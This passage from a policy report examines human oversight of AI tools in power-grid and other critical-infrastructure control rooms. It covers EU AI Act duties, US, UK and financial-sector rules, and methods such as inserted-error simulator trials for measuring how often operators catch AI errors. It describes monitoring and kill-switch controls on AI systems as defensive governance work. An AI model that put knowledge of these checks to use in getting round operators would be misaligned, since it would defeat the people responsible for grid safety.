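Article 14(5) requires two competent people to verify each match made by certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to infrastructure, so Article 14 allows a single operator to approve a switching plan that could black out a city. A company might still want a second check, which would have to be more independent than a signature from someone looking at the same screen.

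### What the infrastructure company must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions require operators to phone the substation before approving a plan and they routinely don't, the deployer is in breach even if nothing has gone wrong.

The company must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. Formal authority may mean little in practice, as Marshall showed. Support should presumably include enough staff. If proper checks take more time than the operators on a shift have, the company will have trouble arguing that it supports them adequately. Otherwise, the company can organise its staff as it likes.

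If the company controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A grid company usually keeps its own record of which lines are in service. The Act does not mention outdated entries, but a record that lists a dismantled line as in service is hardly representative of the grid.

The company must monitor the system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay. The company can realistically suspend use only if it can run the grid without the tool, so this duty makes that ability a legal concern as well as an engineering one. Before introducing a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives.

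High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short to learn much about rare errors. At 20 recommendations per 12-hour shift, one console would produce about 7,200 in six months. A tool that is right 99 per cent of the time would make about 72 errors, and if a tenth of those could cause a blackout, the logs would contain about seven such errors. The Act also does not require the logs to show what the operator did. For biometric identification, it requires a record of who verified each result, but it sets no such minimum for infrastructure. A company would have to record more than the Act requires, and keep it for longer, to calculate its correction rate and false override rate.

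Companies that breach Article 26 risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Other laws govern compensation for damage. National authorities supervise infrastructure AI, even when the same firm developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office would otherwise supervise such systems.

A company can also unintentionally take on the provider's heavier duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a grid company might buy a tool for cutting redispatch costs and start using it to prevent cascading failures. Under the European Union's 2026 changes, the original provider would then have to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless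 it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the tool into a high-risk system. A company planning such a change should therefore check for such a restriction before buying.

Little of this applies to tools that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since July 2026 the AI Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level. So a company whose alarm assistant is not high-risk must support its operators' understanding of AI, but the Act does not require it to show that they can override the assistant.

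### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights law; or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Because indirect harm counts, the definition can cover a faulty plan even if an operator approved it. The classification examples are narrower and often exclude a system because its link to the harm is indirect.

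A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider must report to the national authority once it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

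It is unclear how often the two-day deadline would apply. Most blackouts end when engineers restore the power, so a company could argue that even a very large one was reversible. A destroyed transformer that takes a year to replace would be easier to call irreversible. The AI Act requires a provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on it. A company that builds its own tools therefore needs to know which of its existing reporting duties count as equivalent.

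Near misses do not count as serious incidents. If the operator phones Mill Road, learns that the east line is out and rejects the plan, no harm follows and nobody has to notify the authority, even though the tool recommended an action that could have caused a blackout. The company may need to tell the provider as part of its monitoring duty. It should record the case either way, because the errors that operators catch are evidence of the kinds they might miss.

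### Exemptions for infrastructure

The Act treats infrastructure more lightly than other Annex III uses in three respects.

Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must normally assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use an Annex III system, but infrastructure systems are exempt. These systems are also listed in a national register instead of the EU database that holds most other high-risk systems, probably for security, because a public list of the software that each grid depends on would help an attacker. People can normally demand an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but not when the system is an infrastructure safety component.

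These exemptions are easy to justify for most control room decisions. Opening a coupler is not a decision about any particular person, and the operator has no time to consider individual customers. The exemptions are harder to justify when AI helps to choose which districts lose power in a shortage. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home has a strong interest in how the company made that choice. The AI Act gives that person no right to an explanation, although national energy law might. Even though it is exempt, a company could reasonably assess the effects on customers in advance, because it has to rank them for disconnection long before the emergency.

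### What the law demands of design and of results

Most of these rules concern whether a company has an interface, instructions, trained staff, a way to stop the system, and logs. None of them sets a minimum correction rate or a maximum false override rate. A company's screen, training and logs could therefore all comply with Articles 14 and 26 even if its operators' review made decisions less accurate than the AI's own.

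The Act regulates some results, but mainly those of the AI alone. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level in the instructions. A company can therefore look up the AI's accuracy, *q*, there, but no provision requires anyone to publish *c* or *f*.

Arguably, the Act nevertheless requires oversight to produce results. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", with the aim of preventing or minimising risk. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to a level that it judges acceptable, and to test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. If a provider's risk calculation assumes that operators will catch half of the dangerous plans, the provider needs evidence that they will. On this reading, a provider that never tested its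 operators' correction rate could not show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

This reading is persuasive, but no court has yet applied these provisions to a control room. The opposing view is that Article 14 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do certain things, and a person can be able to override a plan without doing so. Rules about design are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can examine a screen or a training record before any accident, while estimating the correction rate for rare errors takes deliberate tests. A fixed minimum rate might also encourage companies to test their operators with easy errors. These are reasons not to write a single number into the law, but a company that relies on human review in its safety case should still measure how often that review corrects errors.

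### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after their release is due |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, including infrastructure |
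| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply, even if their design has not changed |

The rules do not cover a system put into service before they apply, unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully put one unit into service in November 2027 could keep selling identical units afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in 2030. States or cities own many European grid and water companies, and the amendments do not specify whether that makes these companies public authorities.

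This arrangement spares companies from having to rebuild working systems, but it also gives them a reason not to improve old ones. A grid company might put off installing a better warning screen because the change could bring the whole tool under the Act. A company may also retrain a learning system every season without changing what an engineer would call its design, and the amendments do not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. A company that relies on the exemption should at least record when the first unit entered service and what it has changed since.

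Providers will also have few technical standards to follow. A system that meets a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The Commission also plans further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers.

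A grid company that orders a tool in early 2027 may therefore have to specify its oversight requirements before there is a standard to cite. The contract could require the provider to list the data each recommendation depends on, supply known failure cases for drills, and log every approval and override. It could also require a trial before the tool enters service, in which the company's own operators face plans that are wrong because a database entry is out of date.

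## Oversight rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and regulated sectors

The United States has no federal counterpart to the oversight duties in the EU AI Act. An American grid company has to work out its obligations from voluntary guidance, a little state law and older rules about who may run the equipment. Those older rules are binding, though they rarely mention AI. A British company is in much the same position.

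### Guidance for operational technology

The most specific official advice is guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with its American, Australian and other allied partners. The agencies advise companies to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They do not forbid such control or specify how much is acceptable. The US National Security Agency, a co-author, describes the advice more narrowly in its announcement, which recommends a human in the loop for critical decisions (NSA, 2025).

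CISA's reasons are safety and latency (the delay before a system responds). Safety is a good reason to involve a person, but latency is a weak one because an AI system that is already too slow for a piece of equipment becomes even slower if it has to wait for approval. Latency is a better reason to leave fast control to relays and other conventional automation.

The advice depends on whether the AI only recommends or also acts. Companies can put recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. When AI controls equipment directly, CISA warns that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It suggests building in points where a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a second sensor. It also wants staff to learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear.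 Phoning the substation in the overloaded-line example is one such check.

CISA's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. A narrow reading would allow an assistant such as eGridGPT, since the operator makes the decision, but CISA also warns about false information reaching the people who decide. If operators approve nearly everything a model proposes, the model is in effect making the decisions. A company should therefore apply the advice to safety recommendations too, unless it has evidence that its operators catch the model's errors.

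The guidance also tells companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the quality of the AI's output falls too low, but gives no figures. A quality threshold works only if the company soon learns that an output was wrong. Companies often never find out that a switching plan was wrong, so it is more practical to return to non-AI systems when data is stale or readings conflict. CISA also recommends contracts that let the company switch off a product's AI features and require the vendor to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice.

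The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule unless a regulator has adopted the same advice. CISA acknowledges that current international standards for AI mostly cover office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that industrial sites require.

### California's attempts to require human review

State senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced two bills that would have required human review. The first, SB 833, began as a statement of intent to ban AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure, according to the bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). Later versions would have let AI do both with a person's approval.

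The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) describes the July 2025 version of the bill, which would have applied only to state agencies that run, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. A person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve each plan or action before it took effect. If the agency's oversight staff decided that approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead. Oversight staff would also have been trained and have assessed each system's safety every year.

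The exception sensibly allowed for actions that happen too fast to approve. But the agency would have decided for itself when to use it, and could have found approval disruptive simply because it was short of staff. The bill also did not specify how often periodic reviews had to take place.

The Senate passed the bill with no votes against it. It would have been the first such law in the country, according to *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Transparency Coalition.ai, supported it. The opponents, who included TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, objected mainly to a separate section on reporting incidents, which would have required reports within four hours for urgent threats to the public. They feared leaks of confidential information and reports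 made before anyone understood the problem.

McNerney agreed to remove that section. This met the opponents' main objection, but the section may have been the bill's most useful part. Each report would have had to describe how well human oversight had detected or prevented the incident, and there is very little public evidence on that for infrastructure.

It is unclear how many systems the bill would have covered. The committee cited a survey in which 198 of 204 state bodies replied and none reported a high-risk automated decision system. It found this hard to reconcile with how widely agencies use AI. The survey's definition of a high-risk system centred on decisions with legal or similar effects on people, such as access to housing or credit, so an agency that used AI to manage traffic could have answered "none".

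The Assembly held the bill up in 2025, as DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, reports. In February 2026, McNerney introduced a second bill, SB 1011, which covered electricity and gas utilities, including private ones. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026) sets out the original requirements:

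- A person had to approve every output of a high-risk system, and a licensed engineer had to approve any that amounted to an engineering decision.
- High-risk systems could not carry out actions or update records by themselves.
- Utilities had to test each system for 18 months, with a person approving every change, before using it in operations.

High-risk systems included software that edits the records operators rely on, such as maps and equipment registers. If an AI updated the outage database in the overloaded-line example, a person would have had to approve each change. Requiring approval is a good idea because a wrong entry can cause errors by both the tool and the operator who checks it.

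The bill's main flaw was that its definition also covered old, simple automation. The committee's examples include valves that shut off gas in an earthquake and automatic reclosers, which cut power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault was temporary. Requiring approval could have stopped utilities from using either, and the bill did not exempt equipment already in service from the 18-month test. The association of California's municipal utilities called the requirements a "de-facto ban".

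By May 2026, amendments had replaced these rules with a requirement that the state's utilities commission write its own by January 2028. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), the commission would have had to require human approval for AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or had a material effect on operations. It could also have banned a model that made service less safe, reliable or affordable. The analysis suggests that the commission might have to decide the right level of review case by case. This approach would suit the subject better than one rule for both reclosers and switching plans, but it left the commission to work out how much review each use needs, which is the hardest question.

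Both sides had interests beyond safety. Labour unions sponsored the bill, which originally also restricted layoffs and required 180 days' notice before AI changed utility workers' jobs. Opponents included San Diego Gas and Electric, Southern California Gas, several public utilities and the Chamber of Commerce, which argued that even the amended definition of AI covered decades-old control systems. The state board that licenses professional engineers also opposed the bill.

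The bill passed three Senate committees. On 28 May 2026 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026). CalMatters records that a committee held SB 833 again on 13 August. The two-year legislative session has since ended, so both bills have lapsed.

### Montana's law

Montana did pass a law in 2025, but it requires much less. Its Right to Compute Act mainly limits the government's power to restrict how people use computers. One section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. Whoever deploys the AI must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

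The Montana law does not require anyone to approve an action, watch the system or take a test. It also does not explicitly require a means of stopping the AI, though a policy without one would arguably be unreasonable. The company can write the policy after the system is in use, when it is too late to influence the design. One advantage of the law is that it would not disable a recloser.

Other state measures affect infrastructure less directly. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to adopt protocols against catastrophic risks, but it does not regulate how utilities review AI advice. New York's order of September 2026 requires utilities to list their uses of AI, information a regulator would need before writing rules on how that advice is reviewed.

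### Rules about the people at the controls

Binding rules in the older regulated sectors mostly concern who may do the work and what authority they have. NERC's reliability standards require companies that run the transmission network to fill their real-time control positions with NERC-certified operators. Software cannot be certified, so an AI tool can assist an operator but cannot take the position. The standards do not require the operator to approve every action. Relays, for example, trip lines automatically.

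The companies must also give operators the authority to approve planned outages of their monitoring and analysis tools. This addresses part of what went wrong in 2003, when FirstEnergy's IT staff worked on a failed server without telling the control room. A company should require the same approval for updates to AI tools, whether or not the standard clearly covers them.

US nuclear rules are stricter and forbid companies to let anyone except a licensed operator handle a reactor's controls. Other mechanisms that affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Operators take an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. The shift requirement only partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, because a shift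 spent watching automation counts in full.

In an emergency, staff at a US nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public if a licensed senior operator approves. These rules are long-standing, but an executive order of May 2025 gave the US nuclear regulator 18 months to revise its regulations, so a company should check the current wording. British nuclear site licences similarly require suitably qualified and experienced people for any duty that may affect safety.

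American nuclear plants have so far used AI for tasks far removed from operating the reactors. Diablo Canyon in California uses a language model to search technical documents. CalMatters quotes the head of the model's supplier as saying there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant at present.

US pipeline rules cover controllers' working conditions as well as their qualifications. Companies must define each controller's authority in normal and emergency conditions, limit working hours and review alarms. At least once a year, they must check that controllers' workload leaves them enough time to analyse and react to incoming alarms. Companies did not have to comply with these rules until after the Marshall spill. Of all these rules, the workload check comes closest to testing whether proper review is physically possible, and it would apply equally to AI-generated alarms.

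In aviation, US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give them final authority over its operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as the situation requires. Air traffic controllers also need individual certificates or licences. Rules that establish who makes the final decision are valuable when people disagree. But Enbridge's operators had the final authority to stop the pipeline at Marshall and still deferred to an analyst.

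### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more detailed scheme, which classifies AI by how much authority the person keeps. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is human-AI teaming and level 3 is advanced automation. The grid examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority | A grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
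| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | An alarm assistant |
| 1B | Helps to choose an action | Full | The overloaded-line tool |
| 2A | Carries out actions as the person directs | Full | A tool that opens the coupler once the operator approves |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A tool that opens the coupler while the operator watches |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when necessary | Limited, after an alert | A battery controller that calls the operator when it reaches a limit |
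| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | A controller that no operator watches |

The levels are useful for deciding how much evidence to demand before a system enters service. They also show that automatic action does not always reduce a person's authority, since at level 2A the software operates the equipment only as the person directs.

However, EASA's levels describe the authority a person has, not how they use it. Operators who approve every plan from a level 1B tool without reviewing it still formally have full authority. EASA's guidance partly addresses this with objectives for explaining the AI's output and designing how people interact with it.

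The levels come from a concept paper and are not law. The paper's 2024 edition gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for AI in aviation and on acceptable ways to meet them. EASA would give such material weight when approving a product, but the material does not have the force of a regulation, and an applicant may propose another way to comply. The binding rules on pilots, controllers and equipment apply in the meantime.

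### Britain and its financial regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). In the committee's view, a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach a judgement that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

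Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available. A control room operator who sees only the tool's own data cannot judge its output independently, and 30 seconds is too little time for an operator to review the output and act.

The committee was discussing automated decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, so applying its view to switching plans is an extrapolation. The committee also recommended an AI bill with prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. These are recommendations to the government, so they create no new duties for infrastructure companies.

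Financial regulators have gone further in questioning human approval. Many definitions of critical infrastructure include finance, and financial firms are adopting AI agents quickly. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). According to a survey she cited, 52 per cent of finance firms already use agentic AI, although in trading they mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks.

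Breeden worried that agents might react to the same event in the same way and worsen a market panic. A person who approves one trade at a time could not see this, because each trade might look reasonable. The Bank is therefore considering measures for the whole system, such as a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market. It is also considering arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

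The firms that the Bank regulates had made a similar argument. At meetings in late 2025, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of a separate expert group thought keeping a human in the loop could become difficult as firms adopt AI agents. Firms have an interest in lighter review, but their argument is harder to dismiss because the regulators agree with it.

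Officials at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). The head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also said that accountability for regulated activities and their outcomes must remain clear, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

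In draft guidance of June 2026, the FSB describes oversight as meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Having people approve every decision suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. For highly autonomous AI, people would instead set its limits and decide how much it may do alone. Under the draft, firms should look into reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, and reward staff for the quality of their oversight. The firm and its people remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

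The FSB's focus on incentives is useful for infrastructure, because control room rules usually cover operators' authority and competence but not whether they have an incentive to check carefully. The kill switch is less useful there, because stopping a grid's AI does not relieve an overloaded line.

### Approval, competence or a safe result

These rules take three approaches. California's bills would have required a person to approve each action. Licensing rules require competent people at the controls, and other rules require the company to achieve a safe result by whatever means it chooses. NERC combines the last two. It certifies operators, and it restricts how long a company may exceed certain critical grid limits to at most 30 minutes, and often less, because exceeding them could set off cascading failures.

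| | What a rule might require for the overloaded line | How a company could comply and still have a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An operator approves the coupler plan before the tool acts | The operator approves a faulty plan |
| Competence | A certified operator with authority to reject the plan is on duty | The operator is qualified but has no independent information |
| Result | The south line is back within its limit before it trips | The company complies for years, until a rare error occurs |

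Requiring human approval is the easiest form of oversight to inspect, because a log shows who approved what. It also stops a company from quietly removing the person to save money. But it cannot work for fast or numerous actions. Software that adjusts a battery every four seconds makes 900 adjustments an hour. If each approval took ten seconds, the approvals would occupy two and a half operators full time, and every adjustment would come too late. For slower decisions, a signature shows only that someone approved the plan. If the AI is very accurate, the operator may also override it wrongly more often than they correct its errors.

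Requiring competent people is better suited to emergencies that no rule-maker predicted, because people with knowledge and authority can improvise. But competent people can still miss the AI's errors. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong. A licence is also little evidence of the conditions on a particular shift, so the pipeline rule on workload is a valuable addition.

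A rule about results comes closest to what the public wants, and it lets the company use a relay, a limit or a person, whichever works best. But compliance is hard to prove when failures are rare. If a regulator allowed one dangerous outcome in 10,000 recommendations, a company would need about 30,000 recommendations in a row without one to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the standard. At 20 per shift and two shifts a day, one console would take about two years to produce that many, and a major software update in that time would weaken the evidence. Measuring the time power lines spend above their limits gives earlier warning, but it misses bad plans that happened to do no harm.

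The best type of rule depends on the action. For the battery, a result rule with fixed limits is enough, and requiring approval would only hinder the action. For the coupler, where 15 minutes are available, a regulator could reasonably require approval by a certified operator, but should also require that the operator have time to check and a source of information other than the tool. None of the American or British rules described here requires all of this for a switching plan.

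Rules tailored in this way need a regulator who understands both the equipment and the AI. Opponents of SB 1011 argued that California's utilities commission was not equipped to regulate AI models. They may be right, but a uniform rule avoids that problem only by treating a recloser and a switching plan alike. If the commission lacks the expertise, it could start by requiring utilities to justify their choice of review for each type of action with evidence from their own control rooms.

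## Testing and monitoring whether oversight works

An infrastructure company can employ certified operators, give them a good screen and require their approval, and still not know whether they catch the AI's errors. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, provide a starting point for finding out. They judge oversight by how well it reduces risk, and argue that a person is effective only if they meet four conditions:

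- *Causal power*: the person can change the outcome.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

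Each condition can become a question that an inspector answers in the control room.

| Condition | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | If the operator rejects the plan now, can another remedy still work in time? | Time a rejection and redispatch in the simulator |
| Epistemic access | Can the operator discover that the plan is wrong from something other than the tool? | List the sources of each fact on the screen, and phone the substation |
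| Self-control | Could an ordinary operator still check properly in the eleventh hour of a busy shift? | Rosters, alerts per hour, and errors caught late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | What happens to an operator who rejects a sound plan? | Bonus rules, past incident files and private interviews |

Overseers can have controls and still lack causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence a system but make no difference. For example, a reject button is a pseudo-option if the power line will trip before redispatch can relieve it. Overseers' self-control and fitting intentions depend partly on the job itself. Faas and colleagues point out that long periods of monitoring can be monotonous and remote from the work that experts trained to do.

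Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much of each condition effective oversight requires, because contexts differ. An inspector who wants a pass mark therefore also has to measure results.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether a company meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that operators have been told about automation bias and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but passing the checklist does not show that operators catch errors. In an experiment, researchers count the errors that people detect and override while overseeing the system for a set time. This tests oversight directly, but it requires specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another control room.

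It is also unclear how often to repeat either kind of test. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, the later version of the paper, raises this question again. Langer and colleagues add that, without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications written afterwards.

One proposal is to run an experiment where a checklist leaves doubt. A control room needs a stricter rule, because a failed item on a checklist proves more than a passed one. If the operator has no way to reach the substation, the check cannot work, and no experiment is needed to show it. But if every item passes, the company still doesn't know its correction rate. The company should use the checklist first, then run an experiment for every tool whose safety depends on operators catching errors.

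Langer and colleagues also worry that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. This is less of a problem in infrastructure, where most disputed facts are physical.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends both approaches in its non-binding guide to Article 14, which predates the 2026 amendments. Providers would build in a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs in a test environment. Deployers would use this mode before the system enters service, and again in training, to see whether people notice the errors. The guide also lists 32 documents that may help to show compliance. These include manuals describing the mode but no record of how people performed, so a company could have all 32 without having tested its operators.

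### A trial with inserted errors

A grid company could test review of the overloaded-line tool in its simulator as follows:

1. Engineers choose cases in which they know the true state of the grid. They define a right action in advance, for instance one that brings the south line within its limit before it trips and overloads nothing else.
2. They insert errors of the kinds the tool makes, such as plans based on outdated entries. They include dangerous errors and overloads that the tool fails to report.
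3. Each operator handles some cases with the tool and others without it. A second group gets the same cases the other way round, so nobody sees a case twice.
4. Engineers simulate each operator's final action on the true network and count it as wrong if it comes too late.
5. They run the tool alone on a large set of ordinary past cases to estimate its real accuracy, *q*.

Tests of oversight should score what operators do rather than whether they have doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, but rarely revised their own ratings. At Marshall, too, an operator felt that something was wrong, but the pumps kept running. The experts in *EduPanel* also caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest,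 so a company that tests with large errors will overestimate how many errors its operators catch.

The errors should also be about as rare as in real work, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Suppose 20 operators each spend six shifts a year in the simulator with the tool and receive 20 recommendations a shift, or 2,400 in total. If 60 are wrong, an operator sees an error every two shifts on average, which is still more often than with a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time. Some shifts should contain no errors and others two or three, or operators will stop looking once they have found one.

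Suppose the operators correct 42 of the 60 wrong plans, so *c* is 0.7, and spoil 23 of the 2,340 right ones, so *f* is about 0.01. Without the tool, the operators are right in 92 per cent of cases.

| | In the trial | At the tool's real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 92% | 92% |
| AI alone | 97.5% | 99% |
| AI with review | 98.3% | 98.7% |

Review raised accuracy in the trial only because the engineers added errors for the operators to catch. The company has to calculate the second column by putting the measured *c* and *f* into the joint-accuracy formula with the tool's real *q*. In that column, review slightly lowers accuracy, but it is still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrong override.

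The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.57 to 0.81 for *c* and about 0.6 to 1.5 per cent for *f*, so the trial can't show whether review raises or lowers accuracy. But even at the unfavourable end of both ranges, review does more good than harm if an uncorrected error is at least 2.6 times as harmful as a wrong override, which may be enough information for a company worried about blackouts.

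### How many inserted errors are enough?

A safety case often relies on operators correcting errors at some minimum rate. If they correct every inserted error, the number of trials needed to support that minimum rate is simple to calculate. For example, operators with a true correction rate of 80 per cent would correct 14 errors in a row with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4 per cent. Correcting all 14 therefore supports a rate above 80 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

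| Correction rate to support | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

The company has to choose the number of trials, and how many misses it will accept, before it starts. If it planned 14 trials, saw one miss and extended the test to 22, a team with a true detection rate of 80 per cent would pass about 7 per cent of the time instead of less than 5 per cent. The errors must also be reasonably independent. Showing one operator 14 versions of the same outdated entry would provide much weaker evidence.

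Judging individuals takes far more data. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these insertions, seen by 728 security officers at one European airport over four years. Scores needed roughly 100 insertions per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, at which 70 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between people. The paper recommends at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the officer, which took 214 insertions on average. An operator who sees three inserted errors a year would need about 70 years to see that many. The control room trial measures the team, and the company should not use it to rank or punish operators.

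### Are inserted errors unsafe or unrealistic?

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a working system could cause a real one. Airports, however, insert false threats into the images of 1 to 4 per cent of live bags. When an officer reports a threat, the system reveals whether it was false. If it was, the officer inspects the image again without it, so the false threat doesn't decide what happens to the bag.

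A control room could copy this by blocking any approval of a false plan, but the block might fail, and the operator would have spent several of the 15 minutes on a test. AESIA's rule is right for real-time decisions. It is less clearly right for day-ahead plans, because a separate program would have hours to remove false plans before anyone carried them out. Buser and colleagues mention that officers who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no false threat. A company that tested day-ahead plans would have to watch for a similar effect, because an operator might dismiss a strange but genuine plan as another test.

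Simulator trials avoid the danger but may be unrealistic. Operators know that nobody will lose power, and an invented error may look artificial. The airport evidence suggests that this lack of realism distorts the results but still leaves them useful. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 inserted images to 83 officers. About one image in six looked artificial, typically because the weapon was at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimated that, without these misaligned images, the share of threats that officers missed at the airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

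Buser and colleagues compared officers' scores on inserted images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who did better on inserted images were more likely to pass the covert tests. Detection rates were higher overall for inserted images than in the covert tests, where they averaged 79 per cent. The rate for inserted images rose above 90 per cent in the later years, but some of that rise may have come from officers recognising images they had seen before.

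A control room should therefore expect operators to do somewhat worse in real work than in its trials, and should replace test errors that everyone has learned to spot. The gap may not be the same size as in bag searches, because checking switching plans is a different task. The best way to keep test errors realistic is to take them from the tool's history, including near misses that operators caught.

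### What operating logs can show

Logs cover every shift, whereas trials cover only a few a year. The approval rate, which managers see most often, is the least informative figure. For example, two control rooms could each receive 10,000 recommendations from a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time, and each could approve 9,900 and override 100. This example assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to a right action, and that overriding a right one always leads to a wrong action.

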